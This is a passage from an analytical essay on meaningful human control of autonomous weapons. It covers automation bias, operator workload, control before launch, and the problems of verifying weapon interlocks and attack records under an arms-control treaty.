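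Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that comparing cadets with the public cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and more than half of the 529 cadets contacted did not complete the survey. Half of those who completed it took 12 minutes or less, and none were under fire. An operator near the end of a long shift, with troops asking for help over the radio, has much less opportunity to reconsider.

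Civilian research shows a similar pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Automation bias therefore looks more like a response to having little reason or ability to check the system's output than a fixed human weakness.

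Good software may give an operator less reason to question it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when its accuracy was constant than when it varied. If a program mislabels one target in 200 and an operator judges 50 a day, she sees a wrong label about once every four days, and it looks like the correct ones. As the program improves, she gets less practice at rejecting its labels.

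Operators who work some shifts without the software might stay in practice, but they may still repeat errors they have already learned from it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments from 2023 on a simulated medical task. In one, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its mistakes after the researchers took the program away.

People can also go wrong by ignoring a machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Telling the crew to distrust its computer would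 therefore not have helped. The captain personally authorised the attack, so it would have satisfied any rule requiring a person to order each attack.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza picked by a program called Lavender. The Israeli military rejected the account, and Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds-long decisions was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, much of the important human decision came before an officer saw any particular name, and a rule about the final approval would not have covered it.

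### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A crew close to its weapon has a nearly ideal command link but can still fire on the wrong target. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

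Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's link to their own launchers worked, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had an incomplete picture of the aircraft around them.

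On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is correct, the officer's command led to the attack even though the officer did not mean to order one.

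A task force of the US Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 4,000 flights for every ballistic missile the defenders faced. If the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, crews would have seen four false missiles for every real one. A crew that trusted the screen whenever it showed a missile would usually have been wrong.

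The ICRC mentions air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. The Tornado case is worse in one respect, because the air-defence crew had time to hold fire but saw little on the screen to make them doubt the computer.

### How many drones can one person control?

Armies want swarms partly so that one person can handle many weapons. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The studies were part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that considered teams of up to 250 robots. Supervising here means setting tasks and dealing with problems, which one person can do for 100 robots more easily than they can make 100 decisions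 to kill.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler skill. In two studies with 34 online volunteers, participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to say which of four colours it had been. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task involved no judgement about targets, and the researchers point out that software could do most such monitoring. They consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the manageable number depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

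The usual estimate of that number is called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that researchers calculate it from activity time, roughly how long a drone stays usefully occupied after an instruction, and interaction time, how long the operator spends on each instruction. In its simplest form, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. If a drone searches for five minutes on average before it finds a possible target, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one, fan-out is 300 seconds divided by 20 seconds, or 15 drones.

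The 20 seconds is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how long a careful judgement about a target takes. That is enough time for her to look at a truck, the people near it and the road ahead, but probably not to ask headquarters whether a friendly unit is in the area.

Fan-out is also an average, but drones that fly together tend to detect the same convoy at the same time. For example, 20 drones might each detect a truck and all request permission to attack at once.

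| Time per decision | Attacks one operator can consider in a minute | Time for one operator to answer 20 requests | Operators needed to answer all 20 within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 | 1 min 40 s | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 6 min 40 s | 7 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 20 min | 20 |

An operator who spends 20 seconds on each attack can consider three in a minute. If her commander wants decisions on 20 attacks in that minute, she has three seconds for each, about long enough to read the label.

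Requests that arrive at random cause delays too. If each takes 20 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before she looks at a request as

W = 20ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) seconds

where ρ is the share of her time that she spends judging. With two requests a minute, she is busy two-thirds of the time and the average wait is 20 seconds. With 2.7 a minute, she is busy 90 per cent of the time and the wait rises to 90 seconds, in which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour drives 1.5 kilometres. An operator therefore needs spare time in order to judge fresh pictures, and armies under pressure tend to see spare time as waste. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting software needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

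A fixed ratio of operators to weapons would be a poor treaty rule, because one person might responsibly handle 50 drones over empty sea but struggle with two over a market. A limit on how many attacks one operator may approve in a given time would address the problem of operators having too little time to consider each attack. It could also help investigators, who might notice when a force had attacked more often than its operators could have managed.

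### What the operator must know

The ICRC says supervision requires awareness, time and a means to intervene. A link fully provides only the means to intervene, though it also carries some of the information needed for awareness. The ICRC adds that awareness must be continuous, because a person who looks up only when an alarm sounds must first work out what is happening. It compares this person to someone in a self-driving car who takes over too late to brake.

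The ICRC says supervision does not solve every problem, even when all three conditions hold. Besides automation bias, it warns of a "moral buffer", in which the operator treats the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts responsibility to it. As one safeguard, it suggests that the weapon always alert the operator and leave her enough time to intervene or authorise before it attacks. A treaty would have to set this timing requirement separately from the link requirement.

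These conditions allow software to identify targets for the operator, as long as she can check the identification and intervene. Gubrud and Altmann also require that the commander be able to judge without the machine's assessment, even when weighing the likely harm to civilians. The operator must refuse to use equipment that does not give her positive control over selection and attack. Neither she nor the commander may escape responsibility by blaming the system's technical limits.

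This standard can work for a truck seen in clear daylight video. Software could still point out the truck, as long as the operator could reach the same conclusion from the video alone. A tester could check this by replaying recorded cases with the software's labels hidden and seeing whether operators still identified the targets correctly.

The standard is much harder to apply to radar and sonar. A Patriot crew sees symbols that a computer has sorted, and nobody could work through the raw signals in the time available. Applied strictly, the standard would have kept the crew from firing at the Tornado, but it would also keep crews from firing at many real missiles. Gubrud and Altmann's exemption for defences against incoming weapons is therefore essential to their scheme.

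### Control before launch

An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, yet most people would say the crew controls where it lands. Advocates of control before launch apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. A commander could restrict a weapon to attacking warships within a ten-kilometre square of sea for 30 minutes, after a patrol aircraft has confirmed that no civilian vessels are nearby. SIPRI (2020), in a report written with the Red Cross, treats limits on the weapon and control over its surroundings as forms of human control, alongside supervision during use. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch version of this view, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack.

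Even the ICRC accepts part of the argument, since it does not treat a link as indispensable in every case. In its legal analysis, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, including limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Where the user cannot monitor and deactivate the weapon, the ICRC would require it to destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that deactivates it.

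The longer the weapon is active, the larger the area the patrol aircraft has to check. A civilian boat travelling at 20 knots covers about 18.5 kilometres in 30 minutes. To be sure that no such boat could enter the square during a 30-minute activation, the aircraft would have to check the square and everything within 18.5 kilometres of it, about 1,900 square kilometres in total. If the weapon were active for only five minutes, the area would shrink to about 250 square kilometres.

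*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) suggests that a commander could set such limits in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, the commander would study its behaviour in simulations, slowed down for a system that reacts in milliseconds and sped up for an underwater vehicle that does very little for weeks. She would then write a directive stating what the weapon could and could not do during periods when nobody could intervene, and she would be responsible for the results.

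A commander who has spent days studying a weapon and limiting its task may well have more influence over what it does than an operator who has three seconds to approve its choice. This possibility is a serious challenge to the idea that control requires a communication link.

Devitt also gives the main reason for doubt. She writes that a wealth of evidence shows medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition near the end of life changes quickly and in ways that are hard to foresee. She replies that designers can limit an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what its commander authorised. But following the directive does not help when something happens that the directive did not cover.

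In war, the facts that make a target lawful change all the time. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, and an hour later it may be carrying a family. A soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. The law requires attackers to take every feasible step to call off an attack once they learn that the target is not military, and the ICRC says that instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own. A person can respond to a change the commander did not foresee only by learning of it and getting a command to the weapon in time.

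The word "feasible" explains why the artillery crew may fire a shell that it cannot recall. The crew has aimed the shell at a particular place, and it is in the air for perhaps a minute. A weapon that searches for hours leaves far more time for things to change, and it chooses the place itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch view, arguing that planning offers little control over targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified when the weapon launches.

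A person can control a weapon without a link during a brief attack on an unmistakably military object in a place without civilians. The argument that control requires a link becomes more convincing the longer a weapon searches and the closer it comes to people. A state might still want to require a link for brief attacks, because the limits on where and how long a weapon operates are usually software settings, which an owner can change as easily as the targeting program.

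### What a link rule would need alongside it

A treaty that relied on the link alone would leave level 3 approvals unregulated. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to address training, weapon design and weapon use separately. Kahn and colleagues quote draft CCW text from May 2025 that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text does not specify what a designer should build to do this.

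An information standard could require the console to show the target and its surroundings as well as the program's label. It might also require the operator to record her own identification of the target before the label appears. She could then compare her judgement with the program's, although the robot experiments suggest that many people would abandon their own.

The most important rule about time is that silence never counts as approval. If 20 requests arrive together and the operator answers three in the first minute, the other 17 drones should still be waiting or have called off their attacks. Otherwise an overloaded operator becomes a supervisor who can only stop attacks, and the weapon moves from level 3 to level 4 without any change to its software. A minimum viewing time would remove some of the reward for hurrying, though it would not force the operator to think.

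Gubrud and Altmann would require an unmistakable action to start each attack, which would help prevent accidental orders like the one in Scharre's account of the F/A-18. They also suggest a treaty might forbid control through a brain-computer interface, where a passing thought might count as a decision.

Armies could measure how often operators catch a weapon's mistakes. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In exercises with disarmed drones, an army could plant wrong target suggestions among the right ones and count how many its operators rejected. Operators would probably reject more of them than they would in combat, because they would know that it was an exercise and that nobody would die if they refused a target.

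## Can inspectors confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack without its link?

Altmann, who supports a ban, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify before use that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack without a human command, because its owner can change the software at any time. Verification might be possible for a weapon designed for inspection, but nobody seems to have built one. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), is a four-page overview of possible problems and solutions and does not propose an inspection system.

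Inspecting a weapon can show, at best, that it needs an outside signal before it attacks, not that a person sends the signal. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary at the US State Department, asked how inspectors would know that another computer was not sending the order to fire. Suppose a state flies an unarmed drone 200 metres behind a dozen armed ones, and puts the target-selecting computer and the signing key on the unarmed one. Every armed drone has a working link and a sound interlock, but no person chooses the targets. Jamming would not help the defender much, because the signal would reach the armed drones 25 times more strongly than noise from an equally powerful jammer a kilometre away. A treaty would therefore have to cover consoles and signing keys as well as weapons.

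### What an inspector could see

An inspector cannot infer that a weapon needs a communications link just because it has one. Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the absence of a link is more informative. If a weapon has neither a link nor a cockpit, an inspector can reasonably infer that its makers meant it to operate autonomously.

Even a missing link would not prove a violation. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person may have no link, but it doesn't select a target. The inspector would also have to look for a camera, radar or other sensor that could find a target. A weapon with such a sensor, a warhead and no way of receiving orders would be strong evidence of a violation.

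A state that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to leave out the link, since a radio receiver can cost a few dollars. Inspectors who checked whether weapons had links would mostly find violations that nobody had tried to disguise. These checks would be most useful when a treaty first took effect and states were declaring the autonomous weapons they already owned.

The link's capacity is another clue. If the weapon sends back only its position, the operator cannot see the target, so she cannot be the one who identifies it. A video link at least lets her identify it. The number of consoles at a base is weaker evidence. A unit with 400 drones and three consoles could not control them all individually at once, but it might be keeping most as spares.

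### Reading the software

Because the visible parts prove little, inspectors would want to examine the software. Ford had heard a suggestion that states submit the source code of all their weapons to an international authority, whose experts would certify each weapon. He thought this unworkable, and doubted that states would hand over the code or that the authority could protect it from theft.

States have good reasons to refuse inspectors access to a weapon's code. An enemy can learn how to disguise a tank from the code that recognises one, and may learn how to jam the radio from the code that controls it. Openness that reassures a rival can therefore also reveal weaknesses to exploit. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control in general.

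Access to the code would not be enough, because the code may be too long or obscure to understand. If a drone ran on a million lines of code and an inspector could examine 200 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful review, one reading would take 5,000 hours, or about three working years. The software that recognises targets is usually a neural network, which consists mainly of numbers adjusted during training. An inspector can't work out from millions of these numbers what the network will do in every situation.

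Finding the network would not prove a violation, because a rule that only requires a person to authorise attacks lets software suggest targets. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, another supporter of a ban, warned in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that the owner could remove the few crucial lines of code before an inspection or add them afterwards.

A programmer can also hide malicious code in a program that looks harmless. The Underhanded C Contest gives prizes for doing this. Its 2015 challenge, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, asked for a program that appeared to compare radiation measurements from nuclear warheads but sometimes reported a false match. In the winning entry, by the Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson, two files disagreed about how many bytes a number occupied, so the program misread the measurements. The entry was short, which shows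 that even a small program can hide malicious code.

Even if inspectors overcome these obstacles and certify a fleet of drones, the owner could load different software the next day. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state can update software much faster than it can build missiles or uranium enrichment plants. They consider even intrusive inspections a weak way to verify compliance unless someone solves this problem.

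### Impossible, or only refused?

Gubrud and Altmann argue that proving software contains no autonomous option is virtually impossible, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Engineers can work on methods of proof, but inspectors could use them only if governments accepted the intrusion.

| Obstacle | Could engineers overcome it? | What would states have to accept? |
|---|---|---|
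| The code is secret | Partly, by separating the code that controls firing | Inspection of that part |
| The code is too long or obscure | Yes for a short program, but not for a large neural network | Weapons built around the short program |
| The owner changes it after the visit | Largely, by fixing the firing code in hardware | Slower repairs and updates |
| A computer sends the order | Not by changing the weapon alone | Inspection of consoles and keys |
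| The owner hides other weapons | No | Searches, which might still miss them |

Engineers can prove that a particular program will never send a signal to fire, especially if they keep the program short and write it with the proof in mind. The claim that nobody can prove what software will do has some basis in a theorem published by the American mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, but the theorem implies only that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something such as send that signal.

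Engineers can prove in advance that some software does what its specification requires, and they have used such software on an aircraft. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof of this kind for seL4, a program of about 8,700 lines that forms the core of an operating system. The work took around 20 person-years. Boeing later used seL4 on its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter drone, in a DARPA programme. The programme gave hackers control of one part of the onboard computer, and they could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft. But the helicopter's owner wanted the protection to work, and the owner of an inspected drone might not. An inspector would also have to confirm that the drone was running the proven program and had no way to trigger the warhead that bypassed it.

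States have sometimes dropped objections about secrecy. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to broadcast most of the technical data from their missile test flights without encryption and to give each other the recordings. Each had to judge that getting the other's data justified revealing its own.

Recent work on verifying AI agreements gives limited reason to expect the same with drones. AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford University, is cautiously optimistic about AI verification but doubts that commercial tools will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another, because more access may expose valuable information, while limited access leaves doubts that a treaty's domestic opponents can use to demand more.

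### A weapon designed for inspection

Inspectors may not need to see all the software. In *AI Verification*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes dividing a weapon into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which the owner opens to inspectors. The inspectors assume that AI controls every quarantine zone. They then examine the part that releases the weapon and trace the source of every instruction it can receive. The weapon passes only if every order to fire must come from a human source, through parts the inspectors have examined, and none could come from a quarantine zone.

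A checkpoint between the zones would let some instructions through and block others. For example, it might let a navigation program send coordinates but not an order to fire. A firing interlock in separate hardware would be such a checkpoint. If the interlock's program had 2,000 lines, the inspector who reads 200 an hour would finish it in ten hours.

Inspectors could also test the interlock by assuming that the drone's secret parts are hostile. They could disconnect the drone's main computer, connect their own, and use it to try to arm a dummy warhead. If the interlock blocked every attempt, the secret contents of the main computer would matter much less. The inspectors could not try every possible sequence of signals, so they would still have to read the interlock's code.

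Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons would be hard to divide into zones because their parts are so interconnected. Checkpoints might also slow the weapon down, and opening them to inspectors would create security risks. States would probably have to introduce the design gradually, as they bought new models.

To prevent changes after the visit, Scharre and Lamberth suggest storing the approved code in read-only memory or building it into the circuits of a special chip. Inspectors would still need to know that the chip did what the owner claimed.

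Nuclear disarmament researchers have a method for cases like this, where neither side trusts the other's electronics. The owner supplies more copies than necessary, and the inspectors choose at random which ones to take apart. If a state supplied 100 interlocks, ten of them rigged, and the inspectors dismantled 20, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

A seal could then show whether somebody had opened the interlock's case. One type, developed at Sandia National Laboratories for nuclear treaties, contains reflective flakes set in clear resin, which form a pattern that would be very hard to copy. Inspectors photograph the pattern and check it against the photograph on their next visit. But Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested many commercial and government seals and found that a practised person could defeat most of them quickly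 with simple tools. An army would also need spare interlocks that inspectors had already sealed, so that it could repair its drones.

The protection a seal gives depends on how soon somebody checks it. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and removing the interlock from each takes a technician two hours. With 200 technicians working eight hours each weekday, the conversion would take about two and a half weeks. Inspectors who came once a year would probably miss it, but a team that could arrive at two days' notice might catch it. If the interlock were only software, the army could convert the fleet in an afternoon.

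Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay. An inspector could keep a hash of the approved code, which is a short value computed from the code that changes if anyone alters the program. A device on the weapon could then recompute the hash and transmit it. The device would have to read the memory independently, because if the weapon's own computer calculated the hash, an altered program could report the old one. Mittelsteadt describes such a device as theoretical.

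He also suggests listening to the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit as they run. Different code produces different patterns, so a sensor could be trained to recognise the normal ones and flag any others. Researchers funded by DARPA tested nearly the same idea for detecting malicious software and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that it works on a drone flying past radars and jammers. The method is also poorly suited to advance verification, because a hidden attack mode produces no radiation until it runs, which might not happen until a war begins.

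False alarms could be dangerous too. If an army flew 5,000 drones a day and one flight in a thousand set off an alarm by mistake, inspectors would receive about five false alarms daily. Scharre and Lamberth also worry about genuine alarms. An army might update its software on the eve of a conflict for a harmless reason, and its rivals might take the alarm as proof that it was preparing autonomous attacks.

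Limiting the onboard processor looks simpler because inspectors can see a chip. Mittelsteadt thinks inspectors could use the presence of specialised AI chips to identify systems that need closer inspection, but admits that ordinary processors can also run AI, particularly on small drones. A link rule would also probably permit terminal guidance, and a processor that can follow a tank may also be able to find one. A processor limit low enough to prevent autonomous attacks could therefore rule out the guidance that armies most want to keep.

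Controlling chips is more practical for the largest AI systems than for weapons. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, argues that these systems need so much computing power that governments could track or modify the hardware. A guidance computer that costs $50 to $100 needs far less, so governments could not control it in the same way. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a workable approach for data centres, but says that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons "faces severe political challenges".

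### Cutting the link while inspectors watch

Inspectors could also test a whole weapon. They might choose a drone at random, replace its warhead with a lamp, fly it over a range with realistic targets and cut the link. They should cut it in several ways, such as jamming the radio and disconnecting the antenna, because the weapon might respond differently to each. They should also replay an old order to see whether the drone acts on it. The weapon fails the test if the lamp lights, but a pass shows only that this drone, with this software, did not attack during this test.

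A programmer can make a machine comply with the rules when it detects a test. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University measured far higher emissions from Volkswagens on the road. A drone could similarly keep its autonomous mode locked until it received a secret code or crossed a particular border, and peacetime tests would probably not reveal that mode.

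Link-cut tests are therefore better at finding mistakes than fraud. They would still be worth doing, since a weapon that attacks because of a software fault is as dangerous as one that attacks because its owner cheated.

Large exercises might reveal more. Observers who saw 50 drones continue to find targets under heavy jamming would have good reason to ask questions. Altmann wants states to accept observers at manoeuvres, as they do under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. That agreement requires states to invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops, among other thresholds. A trial of a large swarm might involve 30 people, so a drone treaty would have to count weapons instead. Observers would also miss any testing that engineers did in a simulator.

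### Lessons from tanks and warheads

Altmann would model declarations of weapon types on the CFE treaty. Its members supplied photographs of each type of equipment and, for tanks and heavy armoured vehicles, the gun's calibre and the unladen weight. He would add size for uncrewed weapons. Declarations would let inspectors recognise an undeclared type without opening the weapon, but would not show whether a drone was autonomous.

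Inspectors under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) counted equipment and compared the results with each state's declaration. They had no general right to enter rooms whose only doors were two metres wide or less, because a tank would not fit through them, but such a room could hold thousands of small drones.

A less famous part of the treaty is more relevant to the link. The Soviet Union and its allies had two-seat training versions of combat aircraft, which counted towards the limits because they could carry weapons. A state could exempt certain models by removing their weapon mounts, their arming and firing systems, and any aiming equipment not needed for flying. Other members could then inspect the result. This is a useful precedent for checking hardware that prevents an attack, although a missing gunsight is much easier to detect than a chip that doesn't work as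 declared.

The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At missile bases, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but not their number. Mittelsteadt's zones would offer a similar compromise by letting inspectors see only the part that matters for the treaty.

New START also produced a dispute that is relevant to interlocks. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry out nuclear missions. Technicians removed the switch that enabled the nuclear weapons and a connecting box, then capped the cables. The United States also disabled 56 missile launch tubes on submarines. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that either conversion had made the equipment incapable of nuclear use. Since two governments with decades of experience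 could not agree about these conversions, a larger group of governments would probably disagree about sealed circuits on drones.

Random sampling makes the number of weapons a smaller problem than it first appears. If 5 per cent of a large stock of drones lacked working interlocks, checking 59 drones at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The sample needed barely depends on the size of the stock, which matters because Ukraine alone plans to build millions of drones this year, whereas New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors would, however, need to be able to choose from the whole stock.

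Better-funded inspectors have failed to find hidden stocks. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. None of the programmes it missed had produced a nuclear weapon by the time others discovered them or their governments abandoned them. But a drone workshop is much easier to hide than a uranium plant, and its drones are ready for use as soon as they leave it.

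Russia withdrew from the CFE treaty in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their participation. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The sceptics, and bans without inspectors

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". Altmann, who quotes the line, notes that the commission also recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements, which suggests it thought verification might become possible. Inspectable interlocks could reduce some of the obstacles, but only in weapons whose owners agreed to install them.

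Ford went further, arguing that without verification a ban would constrain scrupulous governments while others ignored it or refused to join, so it would work worst where it was most needed. He cited Russia and Syria, which used chemical weapons despite belonging to the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention has declarations, inspections and its own international organisation, so the example also shows that verification doesn't stop a government determined to cheat.

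Supporters of a ban reply that states respect several weapons bans without verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the prohibitions on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth add that governments can often check compliance themselves. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because its members assumed they could see one another building battleships.

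The comparison with blinding lasers is weaker than it looks, because armies gave up little by renouncing those lasers but could give up a great deal by renouncing drones that keep seeking targets when their links fail. A government may cheat if it thinks a banned weapon is valuable. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Wallach's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also objects that investigators can prove fairly easily that somebody used a blinding laser or a landmine, while a state could conceal that a drone had chosen its own target.

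But better verification might not persuade the states that object to a ban. Altmann says governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, partly over verification. The National Academies examined the technical issues in reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

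Gubrud accepts that it may be impractical to verify that a weapon has no autonomous capability. He would still ban autonomous weapons, and would require states to show that an accountable person decided on each use of force. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also favours checking after an attack, because a difference in software can be hard to detect beforehand.

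## Can it be shown after an attack that a person ordered it?

An army with good records could probably show that an order left one of its consoles before a weapon fired. Proving that a person gave the order would be harder, and the army would have no records for weapons it had kept off the register. Nobody appears to have built the recorders needed for such proof. Gubrud and Altmann outlined the main design in 2013, and Altmann updated it in 2024.

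If an army refuses to hand over its records, or never kept any, investigators have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and sensor data. This evidence is usually weaker, but investigators can gather it against any state, including one that never joined the treaty.

### What the console and the weapon record

Altmann rules out inspectors watching attacks as they happen, because this would hamper the army and might leak information to its enemy. Instead, the army would keep its own detailed records, and inspectors would hold only short codes with which they could check whether anyone had changed those records.

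For each attack, Gubrud and Altmann would have the console save the video and other data shown to the operator, the commands she entered, and codes identifying her and her commander. A second camera would film her hands on the controls. The record would begin just before she selected the target and end with her order to attack.

The console would then compute the short code, a hash of the record. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a 64-character code that begins d7a8fbb3. If you add a full stop, the code begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a video from its hash, or to make a different video with the same hash.

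A small recorder on the console would store the hash and the exact time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier", and they call the recorder a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.

The weapon would carry a glass box too. When the box detected a missile launch or a gunshot, it would record the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its identifier over the communication link, and the weapon's glass box would store a copy.

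Inspectors from the treaty implementing organisation, the international body that would run the scheme, would visit periodically to check the glass boxes and copy their contents. Altmann would also let them download the codes remotely from a national server. If somebody questioned an attack, the organisation would ask the army for the original record, recompute its hash code and compare it with the stored one. Altmann expects such checks to happen months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year.

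Gubrud and Altmann would let the army reveal only selected details. A single hash of the whole record would make this difficult, because inspectors would need the whole file to recompute it. The console could instead hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, then compute a final hash from those three. The army could then show inspectors the commands and give them only the hashes of the other parts.

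Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That describes the hashes, but the thief would also learn when each console ordered attacks. Those times would show an enemy which units were busy and when they rested. The organisation could reduce this risk by collecting the times only after a delay, but a long delay would give the army more time to tamper with the glass boxes.

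### One attack, with and without an order

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck. The table gives invented times for two versions of the attack. In the first, the operator orders it. In the second, the drone's software fires without an order, and the operator quickly sends one afterward to make it look as if a person ordered the attack.

| Event | Ordered attack | Drone fires first |
|---|---|---|
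| Operator selects the truck | 14:03:10.0 | 14:03:20.9 |
| Console sends the order | 14:03:22.4 | 14:03:22.4 |
| Weapon's glass box detects the launch | 14:03:23.1 | 14:03:19.8 |
| Identifier reaches the weapon | 14:03:23.6 | 14:03:23.0 |

In the first version, the launch comes 0.7 seconds after the order, so the order could have caused it. In the second, the launch comes 2.6 seconds before the order, which inspectors would notice from the glass boxes without asking for video.

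The army might then edit its record so that the order appears to have left the console at 14:03:18.4. The edited record's hash would differ from the one the inspectors hold, and their copy of the identifier would still show 14:03:22.4. To escape detection, the army would have to alter both glass boxes before the next visit or download. The boxes therefore need good seals, and frequent downloads would leave the army less time to tamper with them.

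The communication link provides evidence as well as control. Without it, the army could show only that somebody pressed a button and that a drone fired 0.7 seconds later. If 40 of its drones were attacking that afternoon, many launches would come within a second or so after somebody's order, so the timing alone would not show which order, if any, a drone had followed. The identifier in the weapon's glass box shows that the drone that fired was in contact with the console where the button was pressed.

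It would be better to send the identifier with the order than to send it after the attack, which is what both papers propose. Otherwise, a jammer that cut the link just after a lawful order would leave the weapon without its identifier, and the attack would look unauthorised. The console could hash the video as it came in, so sending the identifier with the order would add almost no delay. The firing interlock could also block any order that arrived without an identifier.

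### How many attacks would inspectors have to check?

A computer could match every launch with an identifier, because the codes and times take up very little space. This would find launches without an order from a console, but somebody would have to look at the records themselves to find attacks where the chair was empty or a program entered the commands.

Inspectors could not look at all of them, so Gubrud suggested in 2014 that they might check a quota at random, in addition to investigating suspicious attacks. If a share p of the recorded attacks lacks a valid command, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

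P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

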